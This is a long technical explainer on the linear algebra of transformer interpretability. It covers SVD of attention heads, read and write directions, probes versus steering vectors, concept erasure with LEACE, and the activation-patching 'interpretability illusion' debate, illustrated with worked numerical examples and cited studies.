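An SVD breaks the 589,824 entries of an OV matrix into at most 64 terms, each with a direction the head reads from, a direction it writes to and a strength. *six and a half intuitions for svd* describes SVD as the perfect tool for transformer matrices because they are so large and have such low rank. It is less obvious that people should be able to interpret the individual directions.

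In 2022 Millidge and Black reported that many singular vectors of OV matrices correspond to groups of related tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) credits them with relating these vectors to tokens. They took the dot product of each singular vector with every token's vector and listed the highest-scoring tokens. In one head of GPT-2 medium, words for fire were at one end of a direction and words for ice at the other. They judged that the lists for 70% to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in later layers had a clear theme, while lists from random matrices had none.

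Lists of words are weak evidence, since people can find themes in almost anything and the threshold for calling a theme clear was subjective. The method also didn't work on QK matrices. Removing the "fire" direction lowered the probability of the word "fire" more than removing other directions did. But edits like this rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, probably because several layers do similar work.

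Researchers still use the technique. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) applies it to heads that help GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B recall facts. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses the SVD to find what heads read and write in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies the SVD to MLP matrices, as Millidge and Black did, and presents it as an alternative to sparse autoencoders that takes less compute than training them.

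Ahmad and colleagues tested whether individual directions matter to GPT-2 small's behaviour. They gave every singular direction in the model an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to use as few directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. One task was to complete sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", where the answer is "Jerry". About 9% of the directions were enough to reach an accuracy of 0.70 on this task, compared with 0.79 for the full model. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", about 3% were enough for 0.75, compared with 0.77.

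They claim that pruning has little effect on any of their three tasks, but on the third, where prompts ask for a larger number, the pruned model scored only 0.33 for exact matches.

They also examined head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), which earlier research had linked to the task with names. Its top direction, the one with the largest singular value, mostly picks out the first token of the text, whatever it is, and carries no information about who gave what to whom. Its seventh direction separates names from words for actions, with average readings of +3.52 and −4.44. Its 28th, which has a much smaller singular value than the first, responds strongly to names, especially at their first mention.

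### Why directions might match features

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) explain why singular vectors might match features. They trained a toy model with one attention head and 20 features in 10 dimensions. The head had to attend to another token whenever the current token had one particular feature and the other token had a second particular feature. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along those two features.

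This happens because training makes the score high for one pair of features and low for every other pair, which pushes the matrix towards a single term that responds to only that pair. Franco and colleagues prove that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. When the head had to respond to 20 pairs of features in 50 dimensions, all of them lined up with singular vectors, and the features the head used moved to right angles to each other during training.

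Nobody knows the true features of a real model in advance, so the researchers tested a consequence of the theory. The score for activations x and y is a sum of terms (x · u) × σ × (v · y), one for each singular value σ, where u and v are the corresponding singular vectors. If singular vectors match features, a few terms should account for most of a high score, because a text contains only a few of the features that a head responds to.

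They tested this on the task with names, using GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, a small open model with saved copies from throughout its training. By the end of Pythia's training, one to four terms were typically enough to account for a head's preference for one token over the others. As a control, they rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values, and the pattern disappeared. This is good evidence that the directions matter, but it doesn't identify any feature, and some heads showed the pattern only weakly.

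The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values. This can happen because each term is a singular value multiplied by two dot products. With σ = 10 and two dot products of 0.1, a term adds only 0.1 to the score, but with σ = 0.5 and dot products of 4 and 5, it adds 10. *Small Singular Values Matter* gives another reason for caution, reporting that trained weight matrices differ clearly from random ones at both the smallest and largest singular values. This suggests that training has stored information at both ends.

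The "best" low-rank approximation can therefore be a poor one for interpretability. It minimises the error in the matrix's entries, which amounts to treating all input directions as equally common, but activations point in some directions more often than others. *SVD-Attention* (2026) accounts for this by examining which of a head's 64 possible directions real inputs use. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) interprets only the top three singular vectors of each matrix, so it may overlook directions that matter.

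Singular vectors have two other limits. Their signs are arbitrary, because reversing both vectors in a term leaves the product unchanged, so *Rethinking Contextualization* interprets both ends of each direction. If two singular values are equal, the SVD doesn't determine the directions of their singular vectors. For example, a quarter turn leaves every vector's length unchanged, so any two perpendicular input directions can serve as singular vectors. When singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate their singular vectors a long way, so it would be unwise to read much into any one of them.

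### Where composition stops

You can multiply successive matrices into one only when nothing nonlinear comes between them. Softmax is the first obstacle, because the weights it produces for averaging over positions change with the text, even though a head's OV matrix doesn't. Suppose two earlier tokens would contribute (2, 0) and (0, 2) at full attention. With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the head writes (1.8, 0.2). If changing another word in the text reverses the weights, the head writes (0.2, 1.8).

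Elhage and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing the attention. They run the model once, record every attention weight, and treat those weights as constants. In a model without MLP layers, and with normalisation set aside, the final scores are a linear function of the tokens, so all the OV matrices compose. The resulting matrix describes how information moves in that text. It doesn't explain why the heads attended to the tokens they did, and a different text needs new attention weights.

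MLP layers are a bigger problem, since they have no weights that separate so neatly from the rest and can be frozen. Consider a layer that takes one number x, turns it into (x, −x), applies ReLU and adds the two results. For 3 it computes (3, −3), then (3, 0), then 3. For −3 it computes (−3, 3), then (0, 3), then 3. If you skip ReLU and multiply the two matrices, you get 1 − 1 = 0, as if the layer always output zero. No other single number would work either, because multiplying by it would have to turn both 3 and −3 into 3. You can use calculus to approximate such a layer with a matrix near a particular input.

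Virtual weights are valid up to a neuron's nonlinear function and from the neuron's output to the next layer that reads it, but not across the function itself. This leaves much of a model unexplained, because MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer. Many attention heads also read what MLP layers write, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could explain less than the remaining third.

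## Dot products: reading a feature and writing one

A matrix that reads from the residual stream takes the dot product of each of its rows with the activation, producing one number per row. Chapter 9 of the linear algebra series covers dot products. Courses usually teach them at the start, but Sanderson and colleagues put them after the chapters on matrices because they think people can fully understand dot products only as linear maps.

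### Duality

A number line can be placed diagonally across the plane, with 0 at the origin and 1 at the tip of the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). Projecting every vector onto this line at a right angle is a linear map from vectors to numbers, so a matrix with one row describes it. The entries of that matrix are the numbers where (1, 0) and (0, 1) land. Since (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have the same length, by symmetry (1, 0) lands at the same number on the diagonal line as (0.6, 0.8) does on the horizontal axis, which is 0.6. In the same way, (0, 1) lands on 0.8. The matrix is therefore the row (0.6, 0.8), so projecting a vector onto the line means taking its dot product with (0.6, 0.8).

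Every linear map from vectors to single numbers is a dot product with exactly one vector. This pairing of maps and vectors is called **duality**.

The chapter on duality is worth watching, even though the series goes on to use duality for the cross product, which has little use in interpretability. Researchers rely on duality whenever they train a linear probe. Fitting a probe to activations labelled for a feature, such as whether the text is French, produces a row of numbers, and duality lets researchers treat that row as an arrow and call it "the French direction".

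However, the arrow we get from a row depends on the basis, and the later chapter on change of basis doesn't return to this. In our coordinates, the row (2, −1) sends (3, 2) to 4. Jennifer, whose basis vectors are (2, 1) and (−1, 1), writes the same map as the row (3, −3) and our (3, 2) as (5/3, 1/3), and she also gets 4. If we turn our row on its side, we get the arrow (2, −1). If Jennifer does the same with hers, she gets a different arrow, which she calls (3, −3) and we call (9, 0).

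### Read directions and write directions

A probe's vector is a **read direction**, because its dot product with an activation measures a feature. A **write direction** is a vector that you add to an activation to express a feature. When researchers add one while a model runs, as in Nanda's exercise with happy and sad prompts, they call it a **steering vector**. A computer stores both read and write directions as lists of numbers, but they behave differently when the basis changes.

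If we ignore normalisation, we can change the basis of the residual stream with an invertible matrix A and keep the model's function the same. A write vector v is part of the activation, so it becomes Av. A read vector r has to give the same readings as before, so it becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀr. You can check this by moving the matrix to the other side of the dot product: (A⁻¹)ᵀr · Av = r · A⁻¹Av = r · v.

For example, let A be the shear with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its inverse transpose has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Two features, F and G, have read and write directions that start out along the axes.

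| | Before the shear | After the shear |
|---|---|---|
| Write direction of F | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Write direction of G | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Angle between write directions | 90° | 45° |
| Read direction of F | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Read direction of G | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Angle between read directions | 90° | 135° |
| Activation with F at 3 and G at 2 | (3, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Reading of F | 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
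| Reading of G | 2 | 2 |

All the angles have changed, but the readings are the same. It now matters whether you use a feature's read direction or its write direction. Reading G with its write direction gives (1, 1) · (5, 2) = 7 instead of 2. Adding F's read direction to the activation gives (6, 1), which raises F from 3 to 5 but lowers G from 2 to 1. Adding F's write direction gives (6, 2), which raises F to 4 and keeps G at 2.

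### What cosine similarity depends on

**Cosine similarity** is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at a right angle. Researchers often use it to judge whether two feature directions are related. In the table, the cosine between the write directions rises from 0 to 0.71, even though the model still computes the same function.

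A cosine depends on the choice of **inner product**, a rule that assigns lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one such rule. Others have the form vᵀMw, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that no rule for converting read directions into write directions works in every basis, except the one that turns everything into zero. Choosing an inner product supplies a rule. They also sort common measurements by which changes of basis preserve them. Any invertible matrix preserves rank, only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve angles, and scaling changes lengths.

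This is less worrying for the residual stream than it sounds. With RMSNorm and its gains moved into the weights, only orthogonal matrices are allowed. An orthogonal matrix is its own inverse transpose, so read and write directions change in the same way and every cosine stays the same.

Attention heads have more freedom. In GPT-2, you can multiply all of a head's queries by any invertible matrix and all its keys by the inverse transpose without changing any attention scores, but the cosines between keys can change greatly. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity, so two copies of a model that compute the same function could discard different tokens.

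One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but want anyone drawing a broader conclusion to show that the angles recur across training runs.

### The causal inner product

There may be a better inner product than the dot product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look for one at the last step of the model, which scores each word (they treat tokens as words) by the dot product of the final activation with the word's stored vector, called its unembedding vector. Multiplying the unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix and the final activations by its inverse transpose leaves every probability unchanged, so the probabilities cannot determine which inner product is right.

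They propose a criterion based on meaning. Two concepts are **causally separable** if each can vary freely without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot undergo both changes at once. A **causal inner product** makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

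To find a suitable M, Park and colleagues assume that if you pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its language tells you almost nothing about its gender. Under this assumption, one choice that works is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together. Its inverse shrinks directions where words vary widely and stretches those where they vary little, until the words spread equally in all directions.

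Suppose a vocabulary has only four words: "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). The step from male to female is (1, 0) and the step from English to French is (1, 1), so the ordinary angle between them is 45°. The covariance matrix of the four vectors has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse M has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). M sends (1, 1) to (0, 4), whose dot product with (1, 0) is 0, so the two concepts are at a right angle under the new inner product.

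M also converts read directions into write directions. The gender step (1, 0) is a read direction here, since its dot product with the final activation gives the score of "queen" minus the score of "king". M turns it into (4, −4). Adding (4, −4) to the activation raises the score of "queen" relative to "king" by 4 and doesn't change the score of "roi" relative to "king". Adding (1, 0) instead would raise both "queen" and "roi" by 1 relative to "king", so the model would also become more likely to answer in French.

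Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 with seven billion weights, using 27 concepts such as verb endings, plurals and language pairs. For 26 of them, the difference between the vectors for a pair of words lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much more closely than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product, and the exceptions were mostly between related concepts, such as the verb forms.

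They then steered the model on the prompt "Long live the". As they added more of the converted gender vector, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five. The choice between "King" and "king" hardly changed.

The right angles are weaker evidence than they look. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that they appear practically everywhere, even between concepts that should not have them. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and equalising the spread of the words can also produce right angles. The steering test doesn't resolve this, because the change in "King" over "king" is just the inner product of the gender direction with that pair, multiplied by the steering strength. The choice of M is also not fully determined, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among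 the remaining options. They also don't cover the middle layers, where researchers do most of their probing and steering.

A follow-up paper, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), calls adding a probe's vector to an activation a "type mismatch". Its alternative, **dual steering**, again converts the probe with an inverse covariance, but weights each word by its current probability and recalculates the covariance after every small step. For a sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", the researchers steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs. Ordinary steering gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Dual steering, too, applies only to the final layer.

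### Why a good probe can point away from the signal

Neuroscientists ran into a similar problem with brain recordings. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues warned that the weights of an accurate classifier may not show where the signal is. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a classifier often gives weight to places with no relevant signal because they help cancel noise from elsewhere.

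*Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* gives an example. One measurement equals the quantity you want minus the effect of motion, and another equals the effect of motion alone. Adding them gives the quantity exactly, so the best weights are (1, 1), even though the second measurement contains no information about the quantity.

If these two measurements were an activation, the quantity would write along (1, 0) and motion along (−1, 1). The read direction (1, 1) detects the quantity perfectly. But (1, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−1, 1), so steering with it would add one unit of motion for every two units of the quantity.

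Haufe and colleagues' correction multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the measurements. If the quantity and motion vary independently, each with a variance of 1, this matrix has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the weights (1, 1) by it gives (1, 0), the write direction.

Haufe's method uses the covariance of the activations, while Park's causal inner product uses the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors. Under a change of basis, activations transform like write directions and unembedding vectors transform like read directions. The covariance of the activations and the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors therefore both turn a read direction into something that transforms like a write direction.

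### Probes compared with steering vectors

The most common steering vector is the **mean difference**, the difference between two groups' average activations, as in Nanda's exercise. It doesn't account for how the activations spread around those averages, whereas a probe uses that spread to separate the two groups. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that Haufe's correction turns the standard linear classifier into exactly the mean difference.

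They then built a series of directions running from a classifier of this kind to the mean difference and tested each one on truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. To compare steering fairly, they scaled each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

The best probes gave a random text with the concept a higher score than a random text without it 96% to 98% of the time. The mean difference did so 60% to 89% of the time, but it worked better for steering. When steering truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. In a wider test over ten layers, the direction that worked best for steering was at least as close to the mean difference as the one that worked best for probing in 59 of 60 cases.

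Sentiment was a partial exception. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them steered 27% to 56% better. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering, so the mismatch in texts probably caused it.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a wider gap in Gemma 2-2B. A probe's scores perfectly separated questions about invented places and people from questions about real ones. But adding the difference between the two groups' mean activations made the model refuse less and invent more answers. A direction that did produce refusals had a cosine similarity of only −0.06 with that difference, and 0.12 with another direction that also detected invented names.

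Galeone and colleagues found that a low cosine doesn't predict failed steering. When they asked the model for JSON, one vector both detected and removed unwanted formatting marks around the answer. A mean difference for the same behaviour was nearly perpendicular to that vector. Many directions can detect one feature, so any two of them can be at almost any angle to each other.

The failure of the mean difference on invented names also shows that using the right kind of vector isn't enough. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found more such failures in the attention heads of three models. Some mean differences pointed clearly towards texts that showed a concept, yet adding them reliably suppressed it. Later heads responded as if the concept were absent. Torop and colleagues used that response to decide which vectors to reverse, which improved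 steering in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. A change of basis can't explain these cases, because a mean difference transforms correctly as a write direction, so the cause must lie in what the later layers do with it.

### Where the ordinary dot product works

Dot products are still fine for reading a feature, because a transformer itself reads activations with them and the result is the same in every basis. You need to choose an inner product only when you compare two read directions or two write directions, or when you use a read direction as a write direction or vice versa.

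Adding a read direction r to an activation h always raises the probe's reading, because r · (h + r) = r · h + r · r, and r · r is always positive. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports nearly perfect control with probe vectors by this measure, but adding a large enough multiple of r is guaranteed to succeed. A higher reading doesn't guarantee that the model's output will change. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), adding a probe's direction did make a small vision-language model better at counting objects, while adding random directions made it worse. Adding too much of the probe's direction also harmed it.

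Probe and steering directions are also the same when each group's activations spread equally in every direction around their average. Tilting the probe away from the difference between the averages would then cancel no noise. Real activations rarely spread so evenly, which is why the best probes in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments tilted.

Ordinary steering can also leave other concepts unchanged at the final layer. Park and colleagues (2026) find that this usually happens when the probability already lies almost entirely on words that come in pairs, such as "maintain" and "maintains", which leaves few unrelated words for steering to make more likely. Adding a mean difference often meets this condition, although it can still change the ranking of other words.

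For mean differences in earlier layers, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how well a concept's direction lines up with the vectors that score the next token. Across 24 groups of concepts, this measure correlated with how well steering worked, with coefficients of 0.72 to 0.87. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, steering towards a continent raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. The typical gain was under 0.01 for whether a number is odd or even, where the directions barely lined up.

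## Projections: removing or replacing part of an activation

Steering adds a vector to an activation. Researchers also remove features from activations to test whether the model uses them. If the model's predictions get worse after the feature "this text is French" is removed, the model was probably using it. But the obvious way to remove a feature often leaves some of it behind or damages something else.

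### Removing a direction

To remove a direction u of length 1 from an activation x, you measure how much of x lies along u and subtract it:

x − (x · u)u

In the tiny network with "French" along (0.6, 0.8) and "formal" along (−0.8, 0.6), the activation (1, 3) has a dot product of 3 with the French direction. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which is the formal part. Removing French again changes nothing, because the dot product is now zero. A linear map that changes nothing when applied a second time is called a **projection**.

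You can remove several directions at once by subtracting the activation's projection onto each one, but only if the directions are perpendicular to each other. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) span the whole plane, so removing both from (1, 0) should leave nothing. Subtracting 1 × (1, 0) and 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) instead leaves (−0.36, −0.48), because the two directions are not perpendicular. In that case, you first have to find perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same subspace. If these are the columns of a matrix U, removing the subspace from an activation x gives x − UUᵀx.

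### Orthogonal and oblique projections

An **orthogonal projection** onto a subspace moves each vector at a right angle to that subspace, so the vector lands on the nearest point in it. The formula above is an orthogonal projection, and so is the projection of the plane onto a diagonal number line in chapter 9 of the linear algebra series.

An **oblique projection** moves vectors onto a line or other subspace in a direction that isn't perpendicular to it. You can build one from the change of basis in chapter 13. Jennifer, whose basis vectors are (2, 1) and (−1, 1), writes our (3, 2) as (5/3, 1/3). If she sets her second coordinate to zero, the vector becomes 5/3 × (2, 1), or about (3.33, 1.67) in our coordinates. It has moved parallel to (−1, 1), which isn't perpendicular to the line through (2, 1) that it lands on.

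To remove a feature obliquely from an activation x, you measure it with a read direction r and subtract along a write direction w, scaled so that r · w = 1, which gives x − (r · x)w. For example, the sheared features F and G from the section on dot products had write directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) and read directions (1, −1) and (0, 1). In the activation (5, 2), F had the value 3 and G had the value 2.

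| How you remove F | Result | Reading of F | Reading of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | (5, 2) | 3 | 2 |
| Orthogonally, along its write direction | (0, 2) | −2 | 2 |
| Orthogonally, along its read direction | (3.5, 3.5) | 0 | 3.5 |
| Obliquely, with both | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |

Only the oblique projection removes F and leaves G alone.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) calculates the distortion each kind of projection causes when two features overlap. If their directions have a cosine of 0.8, removing one with an orthogonal projection shrinks the other to 0.6 of its length. An oblique projection can keep the other feature at full length, but it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7. At a cosine of 0.99 the factor is about 7, which also amplifies any noise along those vectors.

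### Why removing the best probe fails

In a real model, researchers don't know the write directions and have to estimate them from labelled examples. They might train a linear probe for the feature and remove the probe's direction, but this usually leaves part of the feature behind.

Suppose the average activations for French and English texts differ by (1, 0). Within each language, the covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), so the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The best linear probe points along (1, −0.5) rather than (1, 0), because subtracting half of the second coordinate cancels some of the noise in the first.

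Removing this direction subtracts 0.8 × (1, −0.5) = (0.8, −0.4) from the difference between the averages, leaving (0.2, 0.4), which a new probe can use. If both languages are equally common and their activations follow bell curves, the first probe is right about 72% of the time and the new one about 57%.

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), deals with this by repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction. Each round also removes information unrelated to the feature.

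### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation, so you need to remove exactly the differences between those averages.

One half of this follows from linearity. A linear classifier's average score for a class is the score it gives to the class's average activation. If every class has the same average activation, every class also has the same average score, and the scores can vary only around that average. The usual error measures are convex, so this variation can't reduce the expected error, and the classifier does best when its scores don't depend on the activation.

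In the example, a map has to send the difference (1, 0) to zero. The orthogonal projection does this by setting the first coordinate to zero and keeping the second. But the second coordinate contains some information about the first, and the best linear guess for the first is half the second. The map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₂, x₂) uses this guess. It also sends (1, 0) to zero, and it changes the activations less on average. If activations are measured from their overall average and the two languages are equally common, the mean squared change is 1 for this map and 1.25 for the orthogonal projection.

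LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes this edit. The edit is oblique because it measures with the probe (1, −0.5) and subtracts along (1, 0). The smallest edit is generally oblique because the requirement fixes only which vectors must go to zero, and LEACE moves the others as little as possible.

For activations with many dimensions, LEACE works in three steps:

1. It subtracts the overall average and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.
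2. It makes an orthogonal projection that removes the differences between the class averages.
3. It undoes the rescaling and adds the average back.

The choice of inner product doesn't matter here. The same edit is the smallest one whichever inner product you use to measure the change.

### What models lose when a feature is gone

The LEACE paper compares its method with INLP on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class. LEACE removed 17. The methods also gave different results for where the model uses the information. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Since INLP removed so much else, we can learn little about parts of speech from its result.

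They then erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of several larger models, one layer after another. They measured prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.57 |
| SAL, an earlier method | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.17 |
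| Guessing from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the models depend on something LEACE removed. The researchers conclude that models rely heavily on part-of-speech information and that SAL would have exaggerated how much. LEACE may exaggerate it too, because after the erasure Pythia 6.9B made worse predictions than a method that ignores context, which is hard to explain by the loss of part-of-speech information alone.

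A probe may also read a feature that the model doesn't need. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small models that match opening and closing brackets. A probe could read a measure of distance from their activations, but removing the 2, 4 or 8 dimensions the probe used had no effect on accuracy. Removing the same number of random dimensions caused large drops. These activations have only 64 dimensions, so removing 8 at random takes away an eighth of the space, which makes the random control much harsher than in LLaMA.

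Labels are a better guide to which directions to remove than how much activations vary along them. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE, which relies on labels, to remove a document's source or language from vectors that represent whole documents. LEACE worked best when that information lay along the direction of greatest variation. But removing the direction of greatest variation without using labels gave less consistent gains and made the vectors perform much worse on a general benchmark.

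### Limits of the guarantee

LEACE's guarantee applies only to linear classifiers and the usual convex measures of error. Suppose one class has the value 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, while the other class is always 0. Both classes average 0, so LEACE removes nothing. But checking whether the value is 0 separates the classes perfectly, and an MLP layer could learn to do that.

A value from the first class is lower than one from the second two-thirds of the time, even without a nonlinear step. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC, a common score for how well a classifier ranks examples, can still detect a feature after the class averages become equal.

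Methods that aim to block nonlinear classifiers have to remove more. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to make the whole distribution of activations the same for every class, and finds that a feature becomes steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions remain. The LEACE researchers suspect that blocking every nonlinear classifier destroys useful information unless you know in detail how the data arose.

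The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole, not to each group within it. Suppose a coordinate averages 1 for female nurses and −1 for male nurses, but −1 for female surgeons and 1 for male surgeons. If the four groups are the same size, women and men both average 0 overall, but someone who knows a person's profession can still use the coordinate to guess their gender.

This may explain part of another result in *LEACE*. The researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used the edited representations to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between the classifier's success rates for women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations.

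When a feature and a task are related, removing the feature can also remove information the task needs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) addresses this with an oblique projection that sends the same directions to zero as LEACE but leaves the covariance between the activations and the task labels unchanged. This projection changes the activations more than LEACE does, unless LEACE already preserves that covariance.

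### Replacing a direction

**Activation patching** is another name for the swap test behind distributed alignment search (DAS). If two inputs give activations a and b, patching from a into b along a direction v of length 1 gives

b + ((a − b) · v)v

This replaces b's component along v with a's. If the output changes as if the feature had changed, you might conclude that the model stores the feature along v.

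Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can be wrong. Their network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and takes the dot product with the output weights (0, 2, 1). The output is x, which comes entirely from the third value. The first value also equals x but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

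Suppose you patch from the input 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5), into the input 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1).

| What you patch | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| The first two values together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
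| All three values | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output completely without changing the third value. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first value and spreads it over the first two. This turns on the second value, which no real input does. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion because the patch creates a new pathway instead of revealing the one the network uses.

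They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the name task from the section on matrices, where the model must end a sentence with the name that appears only once. Heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, and earlier research had found that it contributes little. DAS still found a direction in its 3,072 numbers that seemed to carry this position information.

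The researchers measured how much of the correct name's lead over the other name each patch removed. The DAS direction removed 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the lead. They then discarded the part of the direction in the null space of the layer's output matrix, which can't affect the rest of the model. Patching along what remained removed only 13.5%. A DAS direction in the residual stream did much better, removing 140.7%, or 127.5% after a similar check. (Anything above 100% means that the other name takes the lead on average.)

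### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them helped develop. They accept that such directions exist but see them as a normal part of how networks represent information. They argue that activations usually vary partly within the null space of the next matrix, so a good direction can have a null-space part too.

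They apply the null-space check to the direction (0, 0, 1), which both sides agree carries the signal in the small network. Removing its null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so the check seems to reject the correct direction.

However, this result depends on the length of the remainder. The patching formula needs a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. If you stretch it to length 1, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is the full 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss in this example, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the loss worse. The check still can't detect the illusion here, because (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes too. Its remainder lies along the same line, as it must in a network with a single output. GPT-2's MLP layers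 output 768 numbers, so the check can distinguish directions there.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed which name GPT-2 preferred in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. They would call this a failure to find anything, not an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so three components with an effect this large would be enough to change the answer.

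Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction fitted to so little data may work only for that pair.

Makelov and colleagues had already conceded in a footnote that the labels in their small network are artificial, because rotating its three hidden values can make the suspicious direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. Their case therefore depends on independent evidence that the MLP layer does little in this task. Patching the whole layer provides some of that evidence.

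The conference version of their paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to an answer. Geiger co-wrote both this version and the reply. Makelov, Lange and colleagues still call the effect an illusion, but they now blame naive uses of the method and say it seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

### When a part does more than the whole

In the table for the small network, patching along the three perpendicular directions changes the output by +4, +4 and −4, which add up to the change of 4 from patching everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects approximately add up in this way for any network when the patched change is small. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

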